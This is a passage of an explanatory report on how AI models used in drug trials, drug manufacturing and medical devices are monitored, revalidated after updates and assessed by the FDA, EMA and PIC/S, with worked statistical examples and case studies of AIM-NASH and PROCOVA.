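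When data change gradually, as when a population ages, a model's performance can decline unnoticed for a long time. The guide to the software library *dashi* (2026) therefore recommends setting a limit on the trend in performance as well as on the latest result. It also warns that testing a model on a random mixture of old and recent records can make it look more robust than it is. A sponsor can avoid this by training the model on older records and testing it on the most recent ones.

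### Late and rare outcomes

Monitoring often fails because outcomes are known too late. Xiong and colleagues' model predicts suicide attempts over the following year, so a hospital would have to wait a year to check one month's predictions in full. Patients may already have been harmed by the time clinicians notice that the model's performance has declined.

Drug A's reaction appears within about a day, but it's rare among the participants who are discharged. If the sponsor discharges 1,000 low-risk participants and their true risk is 0.2%, it should expect 2 reactions. An alarm set at 6 reactions would rarely go off by chance. But if the risk doubled to 0.4%, the sponsor would expect only 4 reactions, and the alarm would fail to go off almost four times in five.

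A failure in one subgroup is harder still to detect. If a tenth of reactions occur in participants with kidney disease and the model's sensitivity for them falls from 90% to 50%, overall sensitivity falls only from 90% to 86%. Calculating sensitivity separately for each subgroup would reveal the drop, but each estimate would be based on even fewer reactions.

### Whether drift alarms detect harm

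Monitoring inputs doesn't require waiting for outcomes, but many input changes are harmless. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested how well alarms track real losses in performance, using two public models that detect disease in chest X-rays. They altered the images in 30 ways, for example by blurring, rotating or darkening them. One alarm monitored the models' internal description of each image, and another their scores for five diseases.

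The alarm on the internal description went off in 97% of cases and the alarm on the scores in 52%. On unaltered images, both had false alarm rates of 3% to 7%. The researchers then changed the internal description in six ways chosen so that no model's outputs, and therefore no diagnosis, would change. The alarm on the internal description went off all six times, while the alarm on the scores never did.

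Badea and colleagues also checked whether the size of the drift predicted the rise in the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. The measures based on the internal description did no better than a forecast of the average rise, but three measures based on the models' outputs did. The ranking changed with the definition of harm, and a measure based on the internal description came closest to predicting losses in AUROC. In 22 of 60 cases, the calibration error fell on the altered images.

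The two models had AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71 on these images, below the minimum of 0.75 that the researchers had set beforehand, and the alterations did not come from real hospitals. But two better models gave the same result for the six harmless changes. The researchers also shifted those models' disease scores directly. The alarm on the scores detected all four of the larger shifts, which worsened the Brier score, while the alarm on the internal description detected none.

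An input alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model has become worse. A model can also become worse without triggering an alarm. If Drug B's new vials looked identical to the old ones but had thicker glass, comparing images would reveal nothing, while weighing a few vials would expose the error. This is why PIC/S wants manufacturers to consider a new test whenever the physical objects that a model examines change, even if there has been no alarm.

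Monitoring inputs can still be worthwhile. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, a 2024 study of chest X-rays from the period when COVID-19 emerged, found that performance figures alone did not reliably show whether the data had changed, and that detection depended heavily on the number of images. A sponsor that has to wait months for outcomes could use alerts from input monitoring to decide which cases to check by hand first.

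### When using the model changes the outcomes

A model can look inaccurate because doctors acted on its predictions. Suppose it correctly predicts that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of a serious infection, so 40 would fall ill without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the infections. Only 10 patients fall ill, and the model seems to have overestimated the risk fourfold. Retraining it on these records could make it underestimate the risk for similar patients who are not treated.

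Feng and colleagues describe an early example, a hospital sepsis alert system called TREWS that estimates the risk of septic shock under standard care. Studies published in 2022 found that it led clinicians to order antibiotics sooner and reduced deaths in hospital. As the alerts improved care, patients' outcomes matched the system's predictions less closely.

One remedy is to monitor only untreated patients, but most of them have low predicted risks, so their overall error rate is a poor guide to the model's accuracy for other patients. Feng and colleagues instead compare untreated patients with the same predicted risk over time. If about 40% of the untreated patients with a 40% prediction used to fall ill and 60% do now, something has changed. This method works if doctors' treatment decisions depend only on recorded information, or if any unrecorded differences between treated and untreated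 patients stay constant over time. It detects changes slowly when doctors trust the model so much that they treat nearly everyone it flags. If they treat 95 of every 100 such patients, only 5 remain for checking the predictions.

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) describes the same bias in models that predict which patients will return to hospital. The bias arises because staff give high-risk patients more follow-up care. The paper also raises a different possible aim for monitoring, which is to limit patients' exposure to a faulty model rather than to estimate its accuracy precisely. For Drug A, the sponsor could keep everyone in hospital as soon as it suspected a problem and work out the exact error rate later.

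A harmful model can also look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that offers radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital starts treating only the patients whom a model expects to live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the people it would have helped.

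With invented numbers, suppose each group has 100 patients:

| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours | Model's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive after six months, everyone treated | 70 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Alive after six months, model decides | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, but the model's AUROC improves because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. A team that monitored only AUROC would call the model a success.

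The same change in AUROC can be good or bad, depending on how patients were treated before. In the infection example, a lower AUROC could mean that treatment was working, but for Drug A it could mean that patients were being harmed. All Drug A patients used to stay in hospital, so using the model removes hospital care only from the low-risk group. If more of them die at home, their death rate moves closer to that of the high-risk group, and the AUROC for predicting death falls.

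Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatments, it has not changed the outcomes, so it is useless for that purpose. Their proofs cover simple cases in which all patients previously received the same care and the mix of patients stays constant. In those cases, stable accuracy is not always a good sign. A sponsor also has to monitor the outcome that matters, such as deaths among all participants, and compare it with the outcome under the old procedure.

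### Data that record only what passed earlier screening

A model's training data can differ from the cases it is used on because somebody filtered the data years earlier. The untested compounds that Dunn and Beltran describe now cause this problem, because AI systems that design molecules propose the kind of compounds that chemists used to reject. An unchanged safety model may still score well on the old data, but those data contain little evidence for judging these molecules.

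Dunn and Beltran divide the resulting gap into three parts:

error in the new use − error measured on past data = effect of a changed setting + effect of a changed mix of compounds + effect of past selection

A company can't calculate these parts from its test results alone. Comparing new compounds with the old data can also be misleading about how much has changed. In a hypothetical example, 8% of the compounds that chemists once considered belonged to a suspect chemical group, but only 1% of those they fully tested did. Of the compounds a new AI system proposes, 15% do. That is 15 times the share in the test records, but less than twice the share among the compounds chemists used to consider.

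Records of abandoned compounds can fill part of the gap. Dunn and Beltran cite a study of 51 compounds that a drug company had dropped because of liver toxicity. Researchers put them through two laboratory tests on human liver cells. Both tests flagged 18 compounds, one test alone flagged another 20, and neither flagged the remaining 13. Nobody had established for the whole set which compounds injure people, so the results show where the tests disagree but not how often each is right.

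Clinical trials also filter their data. If the earlier trials of Drug A excluded people with a history of liver disease, the records contain no reactions among such people, however dangerous the drug is for them. An input alarm could detect that they had started to enrol, but it couldn't estimate their risk. To estimate it, the sponsor would have to keep them in hospital after the dose and record any reactions.

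## When the model itself changes after validation

Sponsors usually want to retrain a model that has become less accurate. They may also want to fix a software fault, support new equipment or move to a version they expect to perform better. After any of these changes, the original test results are for a model that is no longer in use.

The way a model changes determines how much of the earlier validation evidence still applies. A locked model keeps the same parameters until someone replaces it. A periodically retrained model is locked between updates, so the sponsor has time to test each version. An adaptive model keeps learning in use and may change every day without anyone deciding to change it.

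| Model | What happens in use | What the original test still shows |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | The parameters stay fixed | How the model performs on data like the test data |
| Periodically retrained | The sponsor replaces the parameters from time to time | How the old version performed, which gives a standard for the new one |
| Adaptive | The model adjusts its own parameters | How the starting version performed before it learned anything new |

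Part of a credibility assessment still applies after retraining. The question of interest and the consequence of a wrong decision don't depend on the model, and the context of use stays the same if staff use the new version in the same way. Careful records of who had the reaction to Drug A are also still good. But the sponsor has to measure sensitivity, calibration and subgroup results again for the new version.

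Two versions of a model with the same score aren't necessarily interchangeable. Suppose the old version of Drug A's model missed 5 of 50 reactions and the retrained version also misses 5, but in different people. A blood test that caught 3 of the reactions the old version missed might catch none of those the new version misses. The sponsor should therefore retest the whole procedure, including any physician who had learned which participants the old version tended to get wrong.

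For an adaptive model, the sponsor could test the updating procedure instead of a single version. It could replay several years of data in order and check the model's performance after each update. This would show how well the procedure handled past changes, but not how it would handle a new one. The data the model learns from can also be faulty. If 4 of 1,000 discharged participants have the reaction at home and the clinic hears about only 2, the model will estimate the risk at 0.2% instead of 0.4%. It may then select more people like them for discharge, and some of their reactions will go unrecorded too.

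### Reusing the test data

The easiest way to check a new version is to rerun the old test, but choosing versions by their scores on that test can inflate the measured accuracy. Suppose Drug B's manufacturer has 1,000 labelled test images for its camera system. Each retraining changes the model's answer on 10 of them, and each change is as likely to correct an error as to create one, so no version is better than another. If the manufacturer adopts a new version only when it scores higher, it keeps the lucky changes and discards the unlucky ones, which adds 1.23 correct answers per attempt on average. After 20 attempts, the measured accuracy has risen by about 2.5 percentage points, while the true accuracy hasn't changed.

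The developers in this example caused the effect just by learning which versions scored higher on the test images. Nobody trained the model on those images. Roth's comparisons showed the same effect on real datasets.

Testing each version on new data gives it a fair score, but those data are much harder to collect for some models than for others. Drug B's manufacturer can fill and weigh more vials, but each update of Drug A's model would take about 2,950 more participants to yield another 59 reactions. A sponsor that already has records of 300 reactions could hold back five sets of 59 and test each update on a different set.

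Even with fresh data, repeated testing raises the chance that a poor model will pass. A model whose true sensitivity is just under 95% has about a 5% chance of catching all 59 reactions. If the sponsor tests ten such versions, each on new participants, the chance that at least one passes is about 39%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, the sponsor could limit each version's chance of passing by luck to 0.5% by requiring it to catch 104 reactions without a miss instead of 59.

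### Small losses that add up

Some updates only fix a fault or support a new camera, so a regulator can't reasonably demand proof that every update improves the model. The sponsor may instead propose to show that the new version is no more than 2 percentage points worse than the last. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, and drug companies use such tests to compare a new drug with an established one.

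If every version is compared only with its predecessor, sensitivity can fall from 90% to 80% over five updates, two percentage points at a time, and every update will pass. Among 50 participants who have a reaction, the number missed would double from 5 to 10. Comparing each version with the original would stop the decline at 88%, but if the first update raised sensitivity to 95%, the second could lower it to 88% and still pass.

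| The new version must come close to | What this prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The version in use | A large drop in one update | Many small drops in a row |
| The original version | A total loss larger than the margin | Losing the gains from earlier updates |
| The best version so far | Both of these | One lucky test result sets a standard that good updates fail to meet |
| A fixed limit, such as a 0.2% risk at home | Unacceptable harm | Any loss that stays within the limit |

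A sponsor can combine the second and fourth comparisons. It should run the original and the new version on the same recent cases, because the original's old score may reflect easier patients. The fixed limit is still necessary because the original may have become much less accurate on recent data, and a new version within 2 points of it could then be too inaccurate as well.

Small margins also require large tests. Suppose two versions of Drug A's model are equally sensitive and disagree on 4% of the participants who have the reaction. For a 90% chance of showing that the new version is no more than 2 points worse, the sponsor would need about 860 reactions, which would take about 43,000 participants. In a test with 50 reactions, a 2-point loss is one extra missed reaction, which could easily happen by chance. A 2-point margin is therefore realistic for a vial camera but not for Drug A.

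### Rules for approving a series of updates

The statistician Jean Feng has studied what happens when a regulator approves updates by a fixed rule. The background to her work was a 2019 FDA discussion paper on medical devices. At the time, the algorithms in these devices could not change after approval. Under the FDA's proposal, a manufacturer would describe its planned changes in one document and explain in another how it would keep the modified device safe and effective.

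In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), Feng and colleagues compared possible approval rules by how often they let through bad updates and good ones. In simulations, model performance often got worse under simple rules that had no guaranteed error rate. The researchers call this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials, where each new drug in a series can be slightly worse than the one before.

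They also designed two rules that control errors over the whole series of updates. One limits the expected number of bad approvals. If ten bad updates each have a 5% chance of passing, the expected number is 0.5, and with a 0.5% chance it is 0.05. The other limits the proportions of bad approvals and bad benchmarks. A benchmark is a version that later updates have to match, and a bad one is particularly harmful because it makes the next bad update easier to approve.

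Feng explains in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) that these guarantees hold only if the data keep coming from the same unchanging source. Sponsors often update a model because the patients or equipment have changed, so that paper looks at approval policies learned from incoming data. The simulations in the earlier paper show how approval rules can fail, but not how often real manufacturers' updates have made devices worse.

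### What the FDA expects when a model changes

In its draft guidance for drugs, the FDA uses the term "life cycle maintenance" for managing deliberate and incidental changes to a model so that it stays fit for its context of use. The agency concentrates on factories, where models stay in use longest. A manufacturer should put each change through the change management system it already has for equipment and processes. Depending on how much the change affects the model's performance, the manufacturer may have to repeat parts of the credibility plan, including retraining and retesting.

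The manufacturer keeps its detailed plan for monitoring and retesting at the factory. If the model is specific to a product or process, the manufacturer includes a summary of the plan in the marketing application. It should also report changes that affect the model's performance to the FDA. How it reports a change depends on how much the change affects the model's performance and the product's quality.

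This arrangement doesn't protect well against losses in performance that add up over several updates. A manufacturer with a small test set could conclude in good faith that each of five updates had no effect on performance, and report none of them. The FDA sets no limit on the total loss and doesn't tell manufacturers to compare new versions with the original. A manufacturer could commit to such a limit and comparison in its plan.

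The FDA also lets manufacturers settle some changes in advance, using tools from an existing international guideline on changes after approval. The maker of Drug B could state in its application which features of the camera model it regards as fixed and how it would manage changes to them. The manufacturer and the FDA might agree, for instance, that retraining the model on new images needs no submission if the new version passes a specified test, but that switching to a different type of model needs the FDA's approval.

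### Change control plans for devices

Device makers have a more developed version of this idea, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, the limits on them and the tests each new version must pass. Once the regulator has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new review. The first plans appeared as early as 2020, years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA issued guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024.

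An important advantage is that both sides agree on the test before there is a new version to defend. But it is difficult to decide which changes belong in the plan. In February 2026, the MHRA, the British medicines and devices regulator, brought together companies, clinicians and regulators to work through three real products. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* records the participants' views, which are not the agency's policy.

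The participants wanted plans to exclude changes that altered the device's intended purpose, raised its risk class or could not be monitored properly. They also strongly agreed that regulators need to consider accumulated change. They wanted a plan to track successive updates against set performance measures and to state when the combined effect requires a new assessment. This would address the problem Feng and colleagues found if the manufacturer measures the combined effect against the original version.

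One of the products, Eye2Gene, analyses retinal scans to help identify inherited eye diseases. Its makers expect to add more genes, and as they do, a fixed set of test cases will become less representative of the product's use. But if they replace the test cases, they can no longer compare results to judge whether the model has become worse. They could keep the old cases to check whether performance has dropped and add a separate set for each new group of genes. For very rare conditions, even a small new set could take years to collect.

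The MHRA workshop also covered going back to an earlier version when an update fails. Participants wanted the plan to state what would trigger a rollback and how users would find out. Going back to working without AI may be harder, because staffing and routines will have adapted to the software. If Drug B's factory had dismissed its human inspectors, for example, it might have to stop production.

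### Annex 22 and the exclusion of adaptive models

European regulators have proposed a stricter rule for factories. The draft Annex 22 covers only static models, whose parameters no longer change, and only those that give identical outputs for identical inputs. PIC/S states that manufacturers should not use continuously learning models, models whose outputs can vary, or generative AI in critical applications, which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In other applications, qualified staff should be responsible for making sure a language model's output is suitable.

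Drug B's camera would be a critical application, so its model could not learn on the production line. The manufacturer could still retrain it periodically and test each frozen version. Under the draft annex, it would have to document any change to the model, the surrounding system or the process and decide whether to retest. If it chose not to retest, it would have to justify that fully, which puts more pressure on it to retest than the FDA's draft does. The manufacturer would also need a way to detect unauthorised changes.

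The annex is less clear about small losses in performance that add up over successive updates. PIC/S wants a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. If that process can be the previous version of the model, no update may perform worse than the version before it, although an imprecise test could still miss a small loss. If it means only the original human inspection, a camera that started out far better than the inspectors could get worse with every update until it only matched them.

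Excluding adaptive and variable models lets an inspector tell exactly which model a factory tested and repeat the test. An argument against excluding them is that a frozen model can still be consistently wrong and may pass the same underfilled vial every time, while a manufacturer can measure a variable model's error rate by running it repeatedly.

The exclusion may change. Responses to the 2025 consultation suggested support for allowing generative AI and language models in medicine factories, according to *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA's page on its workshop of 30 June and 1 July 2026. The agency asked the invited experts how to validate an adaptive model, how safeguards could stay effective as the model behind them changed, and whether some critical decisions should remain off limits whatever the safeguards.

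The final annex is expected in early 2027, according to minutes of a June meeting of European medicines regulators (EMA, 2026), slightly later than the EMA's other estimate. Until then, manufacturers can't be sure whether it will ban models that change after validation from critical uses or allow them under conditions.

### General-purpose language models

The problems of a changing model are more severe for a drug company that licenses a general-purpose language model, for example to pick out serious side effects from the reports it receives. The company usually doesn't know what the model was trained on, the output can vary from one run to the next, and the vendor decides when to replace the model.

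Suppose a company tests the model on 1,000 published reports of serious side effects, 300 of which were in the training data. If the model recognises 98% of those 300 and 80% of the rest, it scores 85.4%. Next month's reports will all be new to the model, so the company should expect it to recognise 80% of them. The company can't correct the score without knowing which reports were in the training data.

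The draft Annex 22 is difficult to apply to language models. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that manufacturers would have to prove that the test data are independent of training data they don't know. He sees a similar problem with explanations, which a language model produces after the fact, and with confidence scores, because the model's probabilities don't measure whether a statement is true.

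The company can largely avoid the first problem by testing the model on unpublished reports that arrived after the vendor finished training it. It also needs a contract that stops the vendor from training later versions on those reports, or the next test will have the same problem.

The scoring rule matters when the model's output varies between runs. Suppose the model always recognises 80 of 100 serious reports and recognises each of the other 20 in half of its runs.

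| How the company scores the test | Reports recognised |
|---|---|
| One run per report | 90% on average |
| Three runs, and one correct answer is enough | 97.5% on average |
| Three runs, and all three must be correct | 82.5% on average |

If staff will run each report through the model once, 90% is the relevant figure. The company can claim 97.5% only if it also runs each report three times in practice and follows up whenever any run raises an alarm, which will produce more false alarms. Repeated runs measure how much the output varies, but they don't replace a larger test, because running 100 reports ten times each tests the model on only 100 reports.

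The wording of the instructions, the documents supplied with each request and the software settings can also change the output. Participants in the MHRA workshop thought that a change control plan could cover small refinements to the instructions if the results stayed within set limits. They thought that switching to another version of the underlying model was riskier and would usually fall outside the plan.

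Vendors can make that switch without the company's agreement. A contract can require notice of changes or access to a fixed version for a set period. The company can also run the same set of reports through the model every day to detect an unannounced replacement. The output varies even when the model hasn't changed, so one different answer is weak evidence of a replacement, and the company has to look for a change in the error rate over many reports.

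When a vendor withdraws the original version of a model, the company can compare new versions with it only on old reports for which it saved the original's answers. It also can't go back to the original if a new version performs badly. The company should therefore run both versions on a fresh set of reports before the original is withdrawn.

### The FDA's proposal for competency assessment

On 18 August 2026, the FDA's device centre asked for views on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. The agency describes its paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, as a basis for discussion, not draft guidance. The paper grades risk by what the software does, from giving general information to acting autonomously, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Covington notes the resemblance to the risk matrix in the drug draft. But the paper's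 first rating concerns how strongly the software directs or takes an action, whereas model influence in the drug draft depends on how much other evidence there is.

The FDA suggests assessing a device's competency, an idea loosely based on how physicians are trained and evaluated. The first stage uses benchmarks, which are reusable tests of particular abilities. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten areas, including recognising emergencies, calculating doses and giving consistent answers when a question is reworded or repeated. The second stage tests the device in more realistic conditions. The options range from tests on past patient records to a prospective clinical study, with silent use alongside clinicians and consultations with actors in between.

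The manufacturer would have to test the finished device as patients or clinicians will use it, not only the underlying language model. This keeps the assessment tied to a particular use, as in the drug draft. The comparison with physicians works less well for updates, because a vendor may replace the model within a week of its passing the test.

After a change, the manufacturer could retest the device on the same abilities and compare the results with those from before the device went on sale. Reusing the same test questions could lead developers to fit the device to them. The FDA acknowledges that public benchmarks can end up in training data and can become so easy that they no longer distinguish good models from better ones. New questions on the same abilities would help, as long as the manufacturer tests both the old and new versions on them.

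The FDA asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitors the device closely once it is on sale. Innolitics, which helps companies develop such devices, favours this because monitoring can reveal failures that no earlier test could predict. But patients would be exposed to those failures before monitoring revealed them, and rare serious outcomes can take a long time to detect.

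Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, adds that the device centre has offered a similar exchange before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. She also points out that acceptance criteria should follow from a statement of what the device has to do, and that the FDA's proposal doesn't discuss how to write such a statement for a device that may keep changing and whose outputs vary.

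The FDA accepted comments until 19 October 2026. It also asked about a voluntary scheme in which the developer of a language model would give the agency a confidential file of information about the model. Device makers could then refer to that file, with the developer's permission, without seeing its trade secrets. The proposal covers only devices, but a similar file would help drug companies that rely on outside vendors' models.

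## Credibility assessments of real AI tools in drug development

The EMA and the FDA have both accepted the AI tool AIM-NASH for use in trials of liver drugs. The EMA published enough detail to reconstruct most of the FDA's seven steps for the tool, although PathAI, the American company that developed it, did not organise its evidence around them. A second tool, PROCOVA, has a full seven-step assessment, written mostly by staff of a company that builds such models.

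### AIM-NASH and the scoring of liver biopsies

In the disease MASH (formerly NASH), a build-up of fat in the liver causes inflammation and scarring. Drug trials measure it by having pathologists score biopsies for fat (0 to 3), inflammation (0 to 3), ballooning (a kind of cell damage, 0 to 2) and fibrosis (scarring, 0 to 4). The scores determine who can enter a trial and who counts as improved, but they are unreliable. In one of PathAI's tests, pairs of pathologists gave the same inflammation score to only 45% of biopsies. Many trials therefore have two pathologists score each biopsy and a third settle disagreements.

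EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) sets out the context of use for AIM-NASH, which is "an aid to a single central pathologist" who accepts or rejects each score. Sponsors can use it to enrol patients and measure outcomes in phase 2 and 3 trials. In the FDA's terms, the question of interest would be whether a patient's biopsy meets the entry criteria or shows enough improvement to count as a response.

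The EMA did not rate influence or consequence. Under the FDA's definitions, the consequence is probably high, because wrong scores could help an ineffective drug get approved or end the development of an effective one. The influence depends on what the pathologist contributes.

PathAI's main test used 1,501 biopsies from three drug trials. Panels of expert pathologists supplied the reference scores. Eight other pathologists read the biopsies unaided, with at least three readings per biopsy, and six used AIM-NASH. PathAI measured agreement with the experts by weighted kappa:

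weighted kappa = 1 − (average gap between the two scores / average gap expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The tool would pass only if the kappa for pathologists using it was no more than 0.1 below the kappa for unaided pathologists, even at the lower end of the confidence interval.

| Score | Pathologist alone | Model alone | Pathologist with model |
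|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.674 | 0.675 | 0.677 |
| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.416 | 0.419 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.562 | 0.563 |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.636 | 0.653 |

The tool passed on all four scores and was clearly better than unaided pathologists on inflammation and ballooning.

However, a trial that adopts AIM-NASH replaces a panel with one pathologist and the model, so the panel is the more relevant comparison. After the EMA raised this, PathAI built a second panel score from the unaided readings. The tool did slightly worse than that panel but stayed within the 0.1 margin. In an earlier study by another team, two panels agreed more closely, with kappas of 0.71 for fibrosis and 0.83 for fat. The EMA accepted PathAI's reply that kappas from different sets of biopsies are hard to compare.

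### What the pathologist adds

The workflow doesn't let the pathologist reject every score they disagree with, although the context of use suggests it does. If the pathologist's own score is within one point of the model's, the model's score stands. The biopsy goes to a second pathologist only if the gap is two points or more. If the two pathologists can't agree, the first one's score is final.

A one-point difference is often enough to change the result. Suppose a patient enters a trial with stage 3 fibrosis, and a year later the model's score is stage 2 but the pathologist still sees stage 3. If the trial counts a one-stage improvement as a response, the patient is a responder, because the pathologist can't reject the model's score over a one-point difference. Ballooning is graded from 0 to 2, so when the model gives a 1, the pathologist's score can't differ by two points. The pathologist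 can then reject the model's score only for another reason, such as a poor slide. In one of PathAI's test sets, the experts gave 49% of biopsies a ballooning score of 1.

In the main test, pathologists differed from the model by one point in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the score, and by two points in no more than 1.8%. The model's score was therefore kept in roughly nine out of ten disagreements or more, which is high influence if influence is judged by whose score is kept when they disagree. The kappas also suggest high influence, since adding a pathologist to the model raised agreement with the experts by 0.017 for fibrosis and by 0.003 or less for the other scores.

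PathAI could lower the model's influence by letting pathologists overrule one-point differences, but relying on their individual judgement would bring back much of the inconsistency that the tool is meant to remove.

AIM-NASH is therefore better described as high risk than medium risk. The evidence is still reasonably strong for a high-risk model, because PathAI tested the model alone as well as the combination, and the model alone passed the same criterion on all four scores.

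The EMA was more lenient about gaps in the evidence because of the pathologist's role. The developers had not trained the model on some kinds of slide defect, and the EMA considered this relatively unimportant because a pathologist is always involved. The tool also highlights areas of interest on the slide. Its highlights for ballooning had a success rate of 87%, but the lower end of the confidence interval was 83%, below the minimum of 85%. The EMA accepted this partly because a pathologist also reads the slide. When laboratories at three sites scanned the same slides, the model's scores agreed 85% to 91% of the time, and only ballooning was demonstrably above the 85% target. PathAI argued that in a real trial the pathologist could ask for a new stain or scan, and the EMA broadly agreed.

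This reasoning is sound for blurred or badly stained slides, which a pathologist can recognise and exclude, but not for a plausible score that is one point wrong.

The tool makes pathologists much more consistent with one another. When several of them used it on the same 79 slides, their inflammation scores agreed perfectly (a kappa of 1). But in the main test the kappa with the experts was only 0.419, which means that much of the consistency comes from pathologists repeating the model's answer, even when it is wrong.

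PathAI (2025) advertised the algorithm as "100% repeatable", which is true when the model scores the same image several times. When staff rescanned the same slide on different days, the scores agreed 93% to 96% of the time.

### What the two agencies decided

The EMA adopted its opinion in February 2025 and attached several conditions:

- The opinion covers only the locked version of the model, with slides from one type of scanner.
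- Drug companies should check whether a drug's measured effect changes if they use the model's scores for the biopsies that pathologists rejected.
- Each application to sell a drug must document every change to the tool since the EMA assessed it, including minor ones.
- After major changes, the tool may need a new qualification.

The third condition addresses the risk that small changes will add up. The EMA has no procedure for amending a qualification opinion, so it will examine the changes whenever a drug company relies on the tool. PathAI had generated all its validation data in the United States, so the agency also recommended including pathologists from other countries in any further validation.

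Pathologists using AIM-NASH were 9.3 percentage points better than unaided pathologists at recognising stage 2 or 3 fibrosis, but 8.6 points worse at ruling it out. A trial using the tool to recruit only patients at these stages would therefore admit more eligible patients, but also more ineligible ones. The EMA considered it debatable whether this weakness was due to chance or a lasting feature of the model.

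The FDA (2025) qualified AIM-NASH on 8 December 2025 and called it the first AI drug development tool to pass through its programme. The agency described pathologists as "fully responsible for final interpretation" and did not mention the two-point rule in its notice. It based the decision on studies in which pathologists using the tool agreed with expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did. According to PathAI, drug companies can now use the tool for the qualified purpose without resubmitting its evidence for another FDA review. This saves work but also means an error missed during validation could affect many trials.

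### When the choice of reader decides a trial

PathAI has used its model to reread biopsies from several completed trials. In a trial of the drug pegbelfermin, the difference from placebo was statistically significant with the model's scores but not with the original pathologist's. In a phase 2 trial of resmetirom, the effect was significant with both sets of scores, but the model's scores gave lower response rates. With the model, 41% of patients on the drug and 19% on placebo improved by at least two points on the combined score for fat, inflammation and ballooning. With the central pathologist, the figures were 56% and 26%.

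PathAI's *A New Path Forward* describes WAYFIND, a phase 2 trial of a three-drug combination in patients with cirrhosis. The combination did not significantly improve fibrosis when pathologists scored the biopsies by hand. PathAI says the trial would have met its main goal if the biopsies had been scored with AIM-NASH.

Either hand scoring missed a useful treatment for patients who have no approved drug, or the model made an ineffective combination look promising. Rereading the same slides can't establish which is true, and a company selling a tool has reason to publicise the trials in which the tool helps. The earlier rereadings partly reassured the EMA because the model lowered some response rates as well as strengthening some results.

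A poor reader of biopsies is probably more likely to hide a drug's effect than to invent one. Suppose 40% of patients on a drug and 20% on placebo truly improve, and a reader who doesn't know who received the drug scores 3 in 10 biopsies by tossing a coin. The reader will report improvement in 43% and 29%, so the difference shrinks from 20 points to 14. If the drug does nothing, both groups get the same inflated rate. More consistent scoring would therefore make effective drugs easier to detect without making ineffective ones look better.

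The argument fails if the model's errors depend on the treatment. A drug might change how liver tissue takes up a stain without reducing the scarring, and a model that relied on the stain would then show a false improvement only in treated patients. PathAI validated the tool on biopsies from trials of a few drugs, so the validation may not cover a drug that works differently. This is a reason to keep the consequence rating high.

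### PROCOVA and smaller trials

PROCOVA (prognostic covariate adjustment) is the method behind the prognostic score on the lowest level of the digital-twin ladder. The score predicts how a participant would do without the drug, and using it lets a randomised trial enrol fewer people. Smith and colleagues applied the FDA's seven steps to this use. Their team includes the three Unlearn.AI employees and Tala Fakhouri, who was once a listed FDA contact for the 2025 draft and now works at the research company Parexel.

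The question of interest is whether the smaller trial still has adequate power, meaning a good enough chance of detecting a real effect. In the context of use, the model supplies the scores, and the sponsor uses their performance on earlier data to calculate how many participants the trial needs.

A hypothetical phase 3 trial in Alzheimer's disease illustrates the method. Without the model, the trial would enrol 1,000 people. The drug has to succeed on both of the trial's main measures at 18 months. CDR-SB measures thinking and daily function, and ADAS-Cog measures thinking alone. The table shows how much the model's scores reduced the variance in data the model had not been trained on.

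| Test data | Participants | CDR-SB | ADAS-Cog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 2 trial, early disease | 453 | 15.9% | 4.5% |
| Study A, control group | 116 and 93 | 14.0% | 1.8% |
| Study B, control group | 136 and 132 | 9.5% | 12.4% |
| Study C, control group (12 months only) | 46 | 21.1% | 30.9% |

Smith and colleagues conclude that the results support a 10% cut, to 900 participants. They base this on the strong CDR-SB results in the phase 2 trial, the most relevant of the four trials. But in that trial, the reduction for ADAS-Cog was less than half of what a 10% cut requires.

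Any loss of power would be small. With a 4.5% reduction in variance, 900 participants give the same precision as about 942 without the model, so power on ADAS-Cog would fall from 90% to about 88%. On CDR-SB, the same 900 would give the precision of about 1,070, and power would rise to about 92%. If the two results were independent, the chance of succeeding on both would stay at about 81%. Even if the model's scores predicted nothing, power on each measure would still be about 87%. The 10% cut in sample size is therefore defensible, but the stated reason for it covers only one of the two measures.

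### Whether the consequence is low

Smith and colleagues rate the consequence as low partly because the sponsor bears the risk of a failed trial. A stronger reason they give is that the trial still assigns people at random, so a poor score doesn't make an ineffective drug more likely to pass.

Patients share the risk of a failed trial, and that risk grows with the size of the cut in enrolment. This table covers the case where the scores are worthless and the sponsor notices too late to enrol more people.

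| Cut in enrolment | Power | Effective drugs that fail, per 100 tested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10 |
| 10% | 87% | 13 |
| 30% | 77% | 23 |

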